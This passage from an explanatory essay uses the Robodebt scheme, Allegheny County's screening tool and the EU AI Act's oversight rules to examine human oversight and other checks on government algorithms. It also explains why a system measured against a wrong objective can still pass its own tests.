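Individual complaints did not stop the scheme because the department could treat each one as an isolated case. Ms Masterton was the first recipient to go to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt shortly after she filed her claim, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government wanted to avoid a ruling on averaging itself. Several suicides among people with alleged debts did not lead to a review of the method either, though some may have prompted a review of the particular case.

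Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most disaster inquiries, because the memos, test results and tribunal decisions existed before anyone knew how the scheme would end. The inquiry can't show how often officials receive similar warnings about programmes that turn out well, or how often they act on a warning early enough that no inquiry follows.

### The case against relying on human oversight

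Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human review. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argues that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

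Robodebt fits the second objection closely. In February 2017, after weeks of public criticism, the government added a manual step before the computer could calculate a debt from averages. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission thought this and other changes were meant partly to improve the system, but also to repair its reputation and avoid scrutiny of its basic features. Over the next three financial years, averaging still contributed to between 52 and 66 per cent of debts. A reviewer who correctly applied the government's rules would have approved an unlawful debt.

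Evidence from Allegheny County counts against Green's first objection. Call workers there had the original records, experience of deciding without a score and permission to disagree, and they caught many errors. The best tenth of judges also improved on their algorithm. Human oversight can therefore work under some conditions, and removing people would also remove those who notice errors. But an agency can't rely on these results if it merely assumes that its own staff work under such conditions. Green proposes requiring agencies to show beforehand that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to submit both claims to public review. Agencies could still use a human reviewer, but they would first have to test whether the reviewer catches errors.

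A trial with planted errors would be a better test of whether staff catch mistakes than a count of overrides. Staff who override 5 per cent of recommendations may be catching every mistake or reversing sound decisions at random. A department could add fictitious cases with known errors to the queue and record how many its staff find. This would be safe as long as nobody acted on those cases.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their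 own safety rules, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's crews, who worked together, did no better than individuals, but two people who check independently may catch more errors. The article gives overseers no guidance for cases where the system works as designed but the design is wrong.

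### What each check can catch

User overrides and appeals check single decisions, while sensitivity analyses and tests on held-out outcomes check the method. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes an assumption or a weight to see whether the result changes, as Nordhaus did with the discount rate. A test on held-out outcomes compares the system's predictions with what happened in new cases.

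| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User overrides | Wrong results in cases where the user has information the system lacks | Mistakes the user shares, and rules the user has orders to apply |
| Appeals | Harm to people who know about the decision and have the evidence to contest it | Harm to everyone else, and errors in a person's favour |
| Sensitivity analysis | Results that depend on one doubtful assumption or weight | Assumptions and outcomes that nobody listed |
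| Held-out outcomes | Predictions that fail in new cases | Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity |

A sensitivity analysis would have revealed Robodebt's central problem in minutes. For the woman who lost her job, a yearly income of $26,000 produces a debt of $6,500 if she earned it evenly over the year, and no debt if she earned it all in the months she worked. The tax office's total is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

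Appeals were a poor check because many people never responded when the department tried to contact them, including about 60 per cent of recipients in the 2015 pilot. Some may have accepted the debt, but others may have moved, been ill or been unable to find their old payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions. It also recommended publishing significant tribunal rulings on welfare, which would help one person's successful appeal benefit others with the same problem.

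### Why a wrong objective passes its own test

Human Services measured success by the share of people contacted who ended up with a debt. Among those who received a first letter between July and December 2016, that share was about 80 per cent. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. Neither side could detect the main error from this figure, because a false debt counted as a success.

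Suppose the department writes to 100 people who owe nothing. Sixty don't reply, so it assigns them debts based on their average earnings. The other forty send payslips that show they owe nothing. The department records a "success rate" of 60 per cent, even though every debt is false. If the letters became harder to understand and fewer people replied, the rate would go up.

More generally, an option's value to the people concerned has two parts:

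V = S + U

S is the part that the system's objective includes, and U is everything it leaves out. A test of the system's predictions compares only predicted S with actual S, so the size of U doesn't affect the result.

In the opening example, an authority that left out the wetland would build plan A, and surveyors could later confirm that it saved exactly 100 lives and 2,000 homes. More years of flood data would show that the computer's forecasts were accurate, but not that the residents would have been better off with plan B.

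The risk score that predicted patients' costs would have passed a test against those costs for the same reason. The Allegheny study has a similar limitation. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified errors by comparing the displayed score with the one the tool should have produced, so their comparison would not reveal any kind of danger to children that the correct score also underrates.

Finding such a mistake takes an independent measure of the goal, such as real payslips instead of averaged income. In 2014, Human Services compared debts calculated from averaged income with debts calculated manually, and it had the result before Cabinet approved the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that agencies open their algorithms and business rules to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.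 With these measures in place, experts outside the department could have run the same comparison without depending on the scheme's budget savings.
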